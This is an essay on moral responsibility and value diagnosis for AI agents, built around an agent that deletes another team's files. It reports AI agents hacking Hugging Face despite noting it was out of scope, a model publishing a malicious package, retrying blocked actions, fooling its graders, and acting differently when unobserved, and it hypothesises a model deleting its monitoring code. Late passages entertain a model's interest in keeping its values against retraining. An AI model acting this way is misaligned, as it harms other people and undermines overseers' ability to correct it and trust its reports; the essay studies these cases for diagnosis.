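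Levy suggests that sleepwalkers follow "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements in which each step triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. A script can respond to cues built into it through practice, such as the layout of the streets, but to little else. An AI agent that has cleaned up many disks in training might have a similar routine of listing the folders, sorting them by size and age, and deleting the oldest. If no step in the routine involves owners, we learn little from it about how the agent would weigh an owner's loss. The comparison doesn't depend on whether AI systems have experiences, because by awareness Levy means only that an agent can easily retrieve a piece of information for reasoning and report, and that the information is already shaping what the agent thinks or does.

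Most careless agents are more alert than Parks was. Levy's everyday example comes from an experiment in which Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants preferred the man whichever quality he had, and they rated that quality as more important for the job. Levy imagines a participant who would have changed his decision if he had noticed its sexism. This participant consciously assessed the criterion he had made up, but not the preference for a man that lay behind it. Levy therefore calls the decision sexist but denies that it expressed the participant's values.

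A female applicant would still want to know about the preference. Levy says we need to know which attitudes behavior expresses because this helps us predict what people will do, but the participant's unexpressed preference also predicts whom he will recommend next. His considered values predict how he will respond when someone shows him the pattern. He may correct himself if he really opposes sexism, and he'll probably defend his choice if he doesn't.

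The careless agent likewise has dispositions of both kinds. The first is how much other people's losses influence it when nobody mentions them, and the second is how much they influence it once it is aware of them. Levy reserves the word "values" for something close to the second. His argument shows that an unaware deletion is poor evidence of values in that sense, but not that it is poor evidence of the first disposition. The researcher needs to know about both, because there may be nobody watching the backup server to point out whose data is on it.

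### Ignorance of fact

Someone who isn't a volitionist can also make this objection. Philosophers who tie blame to quality of will are usually much readier than volitionists to blame ignorant people. They would blame an ancient slaveholder who beat a slave, even if he had never questioned slavery. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them, including Talbert, Elizabeth Harman and Arpaly, require the person to know what they are doing and what will probably result. The slaveholder knew that he was hurting someone. John, who started the treadmill under Mary because he mistook the button for a light switch, made no judgment about whether her safety mattered.

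The agent's mistake resembles John's, and so does much other AI carelessness, such as trusting an out-of-date record or choosing the wrong one of two similar files. Most quality-of-will theorists would therefore hesitate to take such mistakes as signs of disregard. Angela Smith and Gunnar Björnsson are exceptions, because they think that failing to notice or remember something sometimes reveals too little moral concern, as when someone forgets a friend's birthday.

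Even Arpaly's view leaves more room for an inference than this requirement suggests. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is wronging Jim's owner. Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, although he couldn't put this into words. Others disagree about whether Huck deserves praise, and Zimmerman thinks he is to blame for doing what he believed was wrong. But if Arpaly is right, a person can respond to a moral reason without being aware of it. Similarly, a considerate AI agent might hesitate over a folder because of dated measurements and unfamiliar initials in the file names, without ever thinking that the folder belonged to somebody. If a careless agent processed the same signs and they had no effect on it, that would be some evidence about what it gives weight to.

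The answer also depends on which act we examine. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) adapts a case from Holly Smith, the philosopher who named benighting acts. Anne, a trainee lifeguard, leaves a class for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she may miss something important. She misses the lesson on reviving infants. Later, she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs the adult procedure, and the infant dies. Holly Smith would say that Anne's motives at the pool were not bad enough to make her culpable for the failed rescue, because she was trying to save a life. Her decision to leave the class has to be judged separately.

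Goodrich wants to show that Anne can still be partly to blame for the death. He proposes that anyone who does wrong is culpable unless they have an excuse, and that good motives supply the excuse. We can diagnose values without settling that dispute. Someone deciding whether to trust Anne with another pool should pay more attention to the cigarette break than to the rescue, because she knew during the break that she was risking other people's safety. Similarly, we may learn a good deal about the agent's values from its earlier decision to skip a check or drop a warning, and nothing from the deletion itself.

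### Meaning well and doing badly

Many lapses involve no lack of concern, either at the time or earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alessandra, who forgets her dog in a hot van, and cites Matt King (2009), among others, for the point that her forgetting need not come from any ill will towards the dog or the people who love it. If most negligence is like hers, inferring disregard from a negligent act will usually be a mistake.

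*Two Dimensions of Responsibility* (Madigan, 2023) offers an account of what such lapses do show, distinguishing the quality of a person's will from their competence of will, which is how skilfully they turn it into action. In one example, an engineer miscalculates how the seals on the space shuttle Challenger will perform in cold weather. The engineer may care a great deal about the astronauts. To remove any suspicion of moral indifference, Madigan replaces the crew with robots on a purely scientific mission, so that nobody's safety is at stake. It still makes sense for the engineer to blame themselves for the mistake.

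Madigan argues that we respond to competence for its own sake and not just as a sign of motives, because we depend on one another to do our parts well. Pierre, the nobleman in *War and Peace*, orders reforms to help the peasants on his estates but only makes their lives harder. He means as well as any successful reformer, but Madigan thinks he deserves pity, not admiration. Professor Chaos, a character in the television show *South Park*, has plenty of ill will, but we laugh at him when he tries to spread terror by swapping the knives and forks in restaurants.

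People can be angry with a careless agent for doing its job badly without having found anything wrong with its values. But this kind of anger doesn't support moral blame. Madigan accepts that guilt, indignation and resentment are appropriate only if the person's will was morally bad, and adds that the person must be competent.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a lapse reflects incompetence or values. Pierre toured his estates after the reforms, saw the new buildings and believed the steward's records. He may have been incompetent, or he may have enjoyed feeling generous more than he wanted to know how the peasants lived. An AI agent that accepts a report of success without looking further raises the same question. If the agent examined reports closely in other work whenever its own task depended on them, incompetence would be a less likely explanation.

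How someone reacts to discovering their lapse may also reveal more about their values than the lapse did. Coren (2021), in *Neither pardon nor blame*, argues that a person who isn't morally responsible for an event can still deserve reproach for it unless they respond in the right way, for instance with regret. An AI agent can easily produce an apology, so its actions would be more informative, such as whether it warns the other team and looks for a way to recover the files before returning to its own task.

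### Judging concern by results

Levy and Talbert each argued in 2017 that bad outcomes make us read indifference into innocent lapses. If they are right, this would explain why Alessandra seems guilty even though she loves her dog. It would also weaken the common objection that volitionism conflicts with too many of our ordinary judgments. In *Methodological conservatism and the epistemic condition*, Levy rejects the assumption that a theory of blame should preserve as many of those judgments as it can.

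The experiments by Murray and colleagues seem to be evidence against this explanation. The researchers gave online participants stories about a man called Randy, who forgets to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake in the first two studies and to submit a form for a work trip in the third. They varied how much Randy cared about the errand and how stressed he was. In the second study, for example, he learns in a call from work either that he is losing his job or only that he probably won't get a promotion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much he was at fault, how much blame he deserved and how guilty he should feel.

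| Ratings of blame | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 281 | 399 | 387 |
| Effect of how much Randy cared | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Effect of how stressed he was | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.360 |

The effects are given as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. People blamed Randy less when he was under more stress. They also blamed him slightly less when he cared more, except in the third study, where the difference was not statistically significant. Murray and colleagues write in their abstract that care doesn't affect judgments of responsibility. That claim is stronger than these results support, because care had small but significant effects on every measure in the first two studies, and on guilt and moral responsibility in the third.

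The studies show that people can hold someone responsible without thinking that he didn't care. Participants in the second study who read that Randy cared about the errand rated his concern at about 5.8 out of 7, so they hadn't taken his forgetting as proof of indifference. But the story had told them how much he cared. In a real case, people have to work this out for themselves, and the loss may be far worse than a missing cake. Murray and colleagues didn't test whether worse results make people infer less concern, because each story ended the same way for everyone who read it. They also varied the opportunity to remember only indirectly, through stress, which makes remembering harder.

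More recent evidence suggests that people mainly consider whether a lapse was preventable. Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, report seven experiments with 6,181 participants in all. Saying "I forgot" usually increased blame, because people thought the person could and should have prevented the failure. It reduced blame if the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. If people judge AI agents the same way, their anger at the agent that deleted the measurements may mainly reflect how easily it could have checked.

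Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that nobody can infer an AI system's misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. We can describe almost any harm afterward as something nobody intended. If we count this as misalignment, the word covers every failure and no evidence could count against a claim of misalignment. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where courts are supposed to judge an act by what someone could have known beforehand. Investigators should therefore decide what they expect of a system before they learn the outcome.

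In the researcher's earlier invented figures, an indifferent agent skips the ownership check six times in ten, and an agent with due concern skips it one time in ten. Suppose one in twenty skipped checks leads to the loss of something valuable, whichever agent skips it. The indifferent agent then causes a loss in 3% of its jobs and the other in 0.5%. The indifferent agent is six times as likely to cause a loss only because it is six times as likely to skip the check. Someone who already knows from the log that the agent skipped the check therefore learns nothing more about its values from the loss.

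This assumes that skipped checks are equally dangerous whichever agent skips them. An indifferent agent might also skip the checks that are most dangerous to skip, but the researcher could see this from the signs of danger in the log, whether or not anything went wrong. Only one skipped check in twenty destroys something, and the other nineteen are just as informative, so investigating only the disasters leaves out most of the evidence.

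### When lapses depend on who would lose

Levy's limit is persuasive when all we have is one unaware lapse. Such a lapse can still be evidence of low concern without expressing it, but the evidence is weak if most agents who are considerate would have made the same mistake. The evidence is much stronger if the agent's lapses depend on who would bear the loss.

An experiment that Levy discusses helps show why this comparison is useful. Darley and Batson (1973) had seminary students walk across campus to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, the students passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. Because the experimenters decided who had to hurry, both groups presumably cared about strangers to much the same degree, so the gap reflects the effect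 of hurrying. If the experimenters had instead kept the time pressure fixed and varied whether the man was a stranger or a fellow student, a similar gap would have been evidence about whom the students cared about.

Levy thinks that the students who walked past knew what they were doing, so their conduct did express their values, though time pressure brought out their more selfish side. The agent in the folder case had no such knowledge. But suppose, as before, that it checks in 95 runs out of 100 when its own files are at risk and in only 40 when another team's files are, with equally clear signs of ownership. Levy could still say that in each of the 60 runs where it failed to check, its processing never took the owner into account, so the deletion expressed nothing. But a fixed routine that takes no account of owners can't explain why the agent so rarely makes this mistake with its own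 files.

Training might have taught the agent to watch for threats to its own files but not to other people's. Even if the agent would protect others' files once somebody mentioned them, this habit of attention would still show what influences it when nobody does. This reply to Levy therefore works for the agent's unprompted priorities. To learn about its considered ones, the researcher would have to tell it who owns the folder and see whether it then protects others' files as well as its own.

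### Motivated ignorance

The hardest cases involve motivated ignorance, in which an agent fails to see something because seeing it would get in the way of what it is trying to do. This differs from going ahead despite a known problem. METR investigated the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, and Großmann quotes one of the agents involved. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. That agent had seen the problem. An agent whose ignorance was motivated might have concluded, without good reason, that the attack was permitted.

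If concern for the task explains why an agent failed to see a danger to others, the failure counts against its values. But it is puzzling how anyone can avoid a fact they don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example based on Ishtiyaque Haji's work on self-deception. Susan has libertarian friends who say she has no duty to pay taxes. Their arguments don't really convince her, but she badly wants to fit in, so she comes to judge that she needn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes that not paying is wrong. Haji says she is "unconsciously aware" of this, and on his view that is enough for blame. The evidence that Susan deceived herself is also evidence that she knew better, because without the contrary belief she would have had nothing to deceive herself about.

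The same might be true of an AI agent. Mythos 5, for example, admitted possible harm more often when it thought no operator would read its answer, which suggests that its denials didn't reflect everything it had registered. But an agent can also avoid inquiring without any idea of what it would find.

To separate these possibilities, the researcher could vary both whether the folder has an owner and whether finding one would be inconvenient. In half of the runs, the folder belongs to another team, and the file names faintly hint at this. In the other half, it belongs to nobody. In the instructions, the researcher tells the agent either that all owners have already agreed to deletion or that any owner must approve it first, which would delay the job. The researcher then counts how often the agent opens the ownership record. The last two rows of the table show two possible results when owners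 must approve.

| Runs out of 100 in which the agent opens the record | Nobody's folder | Another team's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Owners have already agreed | 80 | 80 |
| Owners must approve: agent avoids asking | 40 | 40 |
| Owners must approve: agent avoids the answer | 70 | 30 |

If the agent avoids asking, it checks for an owner half as often when an owner would obstruct its task, whether or not the folder has one. In that case, it has put its task ahead of finding out, but nothing suggests that it knew who owned this folder. It may have recognised the risk that someone owned it, since the instructions mentioned owners. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who recognises that an act might be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even without believing that it is wrong. On his view, the agent could be to blame if the possibility of acting wrongly figured in its choice.

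If the agent avoids the answer, it opens the record least often when there is an owner to find, even though it hasn't yet read who the owner is. Something in its processing must have picked up the signs in the file names. Those signs don't deter it when owners have already agreed, so they aren't just confusing. This result reflects worse on the agent's values, and it is also better evidence that the agent had the relevant fact in some form.

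Whether the agent had the fact in a form that matters for blame depends on the theory. By Haji's standard, it would probably count as aware. Levy's 2014 account requires that the information shape the agent's behavior, which it did, and that the agent could easily retrieve it in response to ordinary cues. An agent that had steered away from the fact might be unable to report it even when asked about the folder, and then Levy would still excuse the agent. Zimmerman would ask whether the agent believed it was doing wrong, which this experiment doesn't test. So on some views, an agent could have enough information to protect its task from an inconvenient fact but not enough to be blameworthy for ignoring it.

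Training could also produce this kind of blindness without the agent knowing. Suppose that during training, the agent tended to stall and earn less reward when it looked up owners. Training would then weaken the habit of looking them up, especially where owners were likely to hold things up. The finished agent would avoid asking, as in the second row, but it might not notice the risk at all.

Values and awareness are therefore separate matters, even in these cases. An agent with either low or due concern may or may not have registered the danger. But the same observation can be evidence about both. Suppose the researcher initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to low concern and 0.20 to the agent having registered the danger, and treats the two as independent. The researcher then finds that the agent overlooks owners mainly when noticing them would delay its work.

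| | Starting probability | Chance of this finding | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern, danger registered | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Low concern, danger not registered | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Due concern, danger registered | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Due concern, danger not registered | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The probability of low concern rises from 0.30 to 0.70, and the probability that the agent registered the danger from 0.20 to 0.45. The finding that counts against the agent's values therefore also weakens its excuse. The excuse might still hold, because an agent with low concern is as likely to have missed the danger as to have registered it.

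Suppose the researcher now examines the agent's internal activity and establishes that it never registered the danger. The probability of low concern falls only from 0.70 to 0.63, so the volitionist could excuse the agent and still think it probably has low concern.

That result depends on the 0.20 in the second row, which is the chance that an agent with low concern would develop this selective blindness without registering the danger. If this could happen only by accident, the chance would be 0.05, the same as for an agent with due concern. Establishing that the agent never registered the danger would then return the probability of low concern to its starting value of 0.30, and the volitionist would have to give up the diagnosis along with the blame. Whether someone can be biased against seeing a thing without first glimpsing it is hard to find out in people. With a trained model, developers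 could train some copies with a penalty for delay and others without it, then test whether the first group overlooks inconvenient owners more often even when nothing in its processing registers them.

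## What to do with the two verdicts

The researcher can act on a diagnosis of the careless agent without deciding whether it deserves blame. If the agent lacked information, someone should change its setting, for instance by making the delete command display the owner's name. If it couldn't interpret ownership records, it needs a better tool or a narrower task, such as cleaning up only its own user's folders. If it gives other people's losses too little weight, the developer has to retrain it, because a better tool won't change that. Until then, the company should limit what it can delete.

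It also matters whether the agent noticed the risk at the time, because a warning will do little for an agent that thought about the owner and went ahead anyway.

| Diagnosis | Agent was unaware of the risk | Agent was aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Put the fact where the agent will see it before acting | Reward the agent for finding out, or for stopping if it can't |
| Inability | Better tools or narrower tasks | The same, plus an easy way to hand the job to a person |
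| Weak concern | Retraining, with reminders in the meantime | Retraining, with limits that the agent can't get around |

None of these measures depends on whether the agent deserves resentment. After the 2026 attacks, Anthropic asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the setup, which may be false. It also asked them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other ways in when an exercise has none.

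### Who answers for the harm

People may be responsible whatever we conclude about the agent, since each of them might have known better even if it could not. The researcher let it delete folders on a shared server, the other team kept only one copy of a year's work, and the developer may have rewarded speed over checking.

Holding one party responsible doesn't necessarily clear the others. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second study, when the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's rating was 47 and the user's was 87. In another experiment, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm, which lowered their ratings of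 the user's causal role but not the AI's. These are only popular opinions, but they suggest that people don't think the developer's responsibility excuses the AI.

Compensation is also a separate matter. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital managers, points out that New Zealand compensates injured patients through a public scheme and leaves reckless practitioners to the criminal law. The company could likewise pay for the lost measurements without deciding what the agent deserves. A letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, complains that the earliest attack went undetected for roughly three months, which is a criticism of Anthropic's monitoring.

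### Blameless review and just culture

Aviation, medicine and software engineering all have ways of investigating mistakes without first looking for a culprit. People hide their errors if they expect punishment, and then nobody learns from them. Software engineers call such an investigation a blameless postmortem. In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA scheme within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation involved no crime or accident and they meet some other conditions. The scheme received over 30,000 reports in 1995.

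In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason estimates that perhaps 90% of unsafe acts are blameless. He still opposes a complete amnesty, arguing that workers would lose faith in a system that also excused sabotage or drunkenness. He calls the alternative a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes safely but know which conduct is unacceptable.

Reason offers a decision tree for deciding where an act falls. An investigator first asks whether the person intended both the act and its consequences, which would suggest sabotage. If not, the investigator asks whether drugs or alcohol played a part and whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure. Breaking a good procedure may be reckless, but breaking an unworkable one points to a fault in the system. If the person didn't knowingly break a procedure, the investigator applies Neil Johnston's substitution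 test by asking whether someone else with comparable qualifications and experience would probably have done the same. If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, the investigator checks for poor training, selection or inexperience before considering negligence. NHS Improvement, in England, and the Finnish transport agency Traficom have both published charts based on Reason's work.

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx, an engineer and lawyer, divides unsafe conduct differently, into three kinds: human error, which is inadvertent; at-risk behavior, such as taking a shortcut that seems harmless; and recklessness, which means choosing to put others in danger. A tutorial by Sophia summarises his recommended responses as consoling, coaching and sanctioning. In each case, he wants managers to judge the choice, not the outcome.

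In later slides, Marx describes at-risk behavior as a choice made "thinking in safe place". That fits Mythos 5 well if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. But Marx's category covers both someone with good reason to feel safe and someone who has talked himself into feeling safe, and that difference matters a great deal for value diagnosis. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* questions whether anyone, even a confident prosecutor, can reliably recognise negligence.

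Reason's question about training also works badly for models. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. He failed the substitution test, but Reason attributes the error to the system because the technician was largely self-taught and poorly supervised. His motives were good, and poor training explained his bad habits. An AI model's training shapes its values as well as its habits, so an investigator could attribute almost any failure to training and call it system-induced, even if the model cared nothing for other people. That might be right about blame, but it wouldn't establish whether the model's values were good.

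### Would a comparable model have done the same?

The substitution test is easier to run on models than on people, because investigators can give another model the same record and see what it does. Anthropic did this with nine of its models, replaying a single turn from just before each harmful step. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, it held back in about 23% of replays. Most of the others held back in 53% to 67% of replays, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always did. Mythos 5 therefore failed the test, which suggests that the situation alone doesn't explain its conduct.

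When the research model was about to move on to neighboring systems, it almost never held back. The newer Opus 5 almost never did either, but the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. An investigator would therefore excuse the research model if they compared it only with Opus 5, but not if they compared it with the older models.

The test is unreliable when all the comparable models share a fault. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Six of the nine models never backed off within ten actions, and the best did so only about 14% of the time. A model that kept attacking would therefore pass the test, since most of its peers would have done the same. But models from one developer may all have the same defect because they share much of their training, so passing shows only that the fault isn't unique to that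 model. A shared fault is also harder to fix by replacing the model, because the replacement may have it too.

The test can also fail for people. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing standards about half the time. Their colleagues would often skip washing too, because hospitals have come to tolerate it, but it looks reckless to outsiders.

A better test would substitute models from other developers, versions of the same model with different training, and careful people, though each substitute would have to continue from another model's record rather than its own. In July, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with an imagined person, and thought that a human participant who went to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. Investigators should also set a standard of conduct that doesn't depend on how many models meet it.

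### Keeping the value question open

A review that sets blame aside may also set aside the value question. In its July report, Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The report also judged the failure mainly operational, a view the company later revised.

The two coincided, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Anthropic has since explained that its wish to disclose the attacks quickly limited its first analysis. The July report also didn't ignore values entirely, since it promised more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone. A company can take full responsibility for a model and still conclude that the model has bad values.

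A hospital that investigates a nurse's mistake can usually assume that she cares about her patients, but we can't assume the same of a new model. The company may also prefer an innocent explanation, since a misconfigured server may be much cheaper to fix than the model, and blaming the server may still sound humble. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* warns that the lab investigating its own model has the fastest access to the evidence, but also strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story too soon.

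The simplest safeguard is to require a separate finding about values. The reviewers could leave out blame but would have to record the evidence for and against each of the five explanations, including indifference. Two days before Anthropic's July report, METR proposed that, after such incidents, researchers from outside the company investigate the causes and what the AI systems tend to do (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

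Part of the case for protecting people who report their mistakes also applies to models. A pilot who sees a colleague punished for a frank report may stop reporting. Anthropic worries that training models on their written reasoning would teach them to hide their real thinking. It tries to avoid such training, although it found that some runs had included it by accident. If an agent writes that it skipped a check to save time, its developer should be wary of penalising the admission, even if the agent is entirely to blame for skipping the check.

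### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the researcher has ruled out an honest slip and has to decide whether the cause was inability or indifference. The agent will do 1,000 more clean-ups this year. Without a remedy, it will cause a $10,000 loss in 3% of them.

For $20,000, the company can buy a tool that explains ownership records. The tool cuts expected losses from 30 to 5 if the agent couldn't read the records, but only to 24 if the agent could read them and was indifferent. Retraining the agent to give other people's data more weight costs $100,000 and leaves 5 expected losses if the agent was indifferent, or 24 if it couldn't read the records. Retraining, unlike the tool, would also prevent the $250,000 of damage that an indifferent agent would do in other kinds of work.

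| Cost of remedy plus remaining losses | Agent was unable | Agent was indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool only | $70,000 | $510,000 |
| Retraining only | $340,000 | $150,000 |
| Both | $170,000 | $170,000 |

Treating indifference as inability costs an extra $360,000, because the company buys the tool when it should have retrained the agent. The opposite mistake costs an extra $270,000. If the company could afford only one remedy, it should retrain the agent once the probability of indifference exceeds about 43%.

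Treating indifference as inability is the more expensive mistake here only because an indifferent agent also does damage in its other work. If the agent only cleaned up disks, that mistake would cost just $110,000 extra, and the company should retrain only if the probability of indifference was above 71%.

If the company can afford both remedies, it should use both whenever the probability of indifference is between about 23% and 89%. The researcher's earlier calculation gave indifference a probability of 0.54 and inability 0.10. Excluding honest slips raises the probability of indifference to about 84%, which is still within that range, so the cheap tool is worth adding. Precise diagnosis matters most when remedies are expensive or interfere with one another.

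The two verdicts can interfere with each other. If the developer penalises an agent for lapses the agent can't recognise, it may learn to refuse work or ask about everything. Anthropic once had weak evidence that training Mythos 5 to accept failure made the model lazier, but no longer thinks this training was particularly responsible. Anthropic instead trained the released version with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Such a penalty could also discourage an agent from asking who owns a folder.

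The opposite mistake can leave people relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code its company uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

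Anthropic's tests suggest that a block can help with diagnosis. When Anthropic simulated an automatic block on dangerous actions, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the action that had just been blocked. This persistence shows that a block alone would be a risky remedy, but it doesn't prove indifference, since a model might mistake the block for a technical fault.

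### Whether retraining is a punishment

If retraining or withdrawing a model is a punishment, the developer needs a finding of blame to justify it. There is a serious case that it is. Marx defines disciplinary action as harm that an authority imposes to deter future misconduct. In some kinds of training, the developer gives the model a lower score when it behaves badly, so that it will behave that way less often. Marx also quotes a commentary on the Model Penal Code that defends punishing negligence because the prospect of punishment gives people another motive to take care. Developers intend a low score to have much the same effect.

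It is uncertain whether overwriting a model's values harms it. But if a model has any interest in keeping its values or staying in use, it's convenient for its developer to call the loss of either a repair. People have sometimes avoided having to prove wrongdoing by describing confinement as treatment. Someone who takes seriously the possibility that a model has such interests could reasonably ask for a finding of blame before a developer overwrites its values.

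The best argument for the other side is based on a case with a hundred copies of the agent, only one of which has deleted anybody's data. The developer would retrain all of them because they share the same disposition. As punishment, this would be unfair to the other ninety-nine, but it makes sense as quarantine or repair. We can isolate people who carry a dangerous infection without blaming them, even if they haven't infected anyone.

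Developers also correct models before the models have hurt anyone. In February, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its graders, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It's hard to see whom this could have punished, since the company abandoned the version that showed those signs. Reason similarly thinks that a pilot's history of slips doesn't necessarily make the latest error more blameworthy, but may still call for corrective training or a different job.

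The second case seems stronger for most retraining and withdrawal, but a company can still use either as a sanction. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed, and a patient's death added 70, so a nurse could lose her job over an error that would have earned her only a warning if the patient had survived. If the company withdrew the agent only because the measurements had no backup, it would be reacting to the harm and not to the risk of another deletion.

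Even quarantining people is justified only while the danger lasts and only if no milder measure would do. If models have interests that count, a developer should likewise have good evidence of the fault, use the mildest remedy that works, and lift the limits once the agent reliably checks who owns a folder. The developer could do all this without judging the agent guilty of anything.
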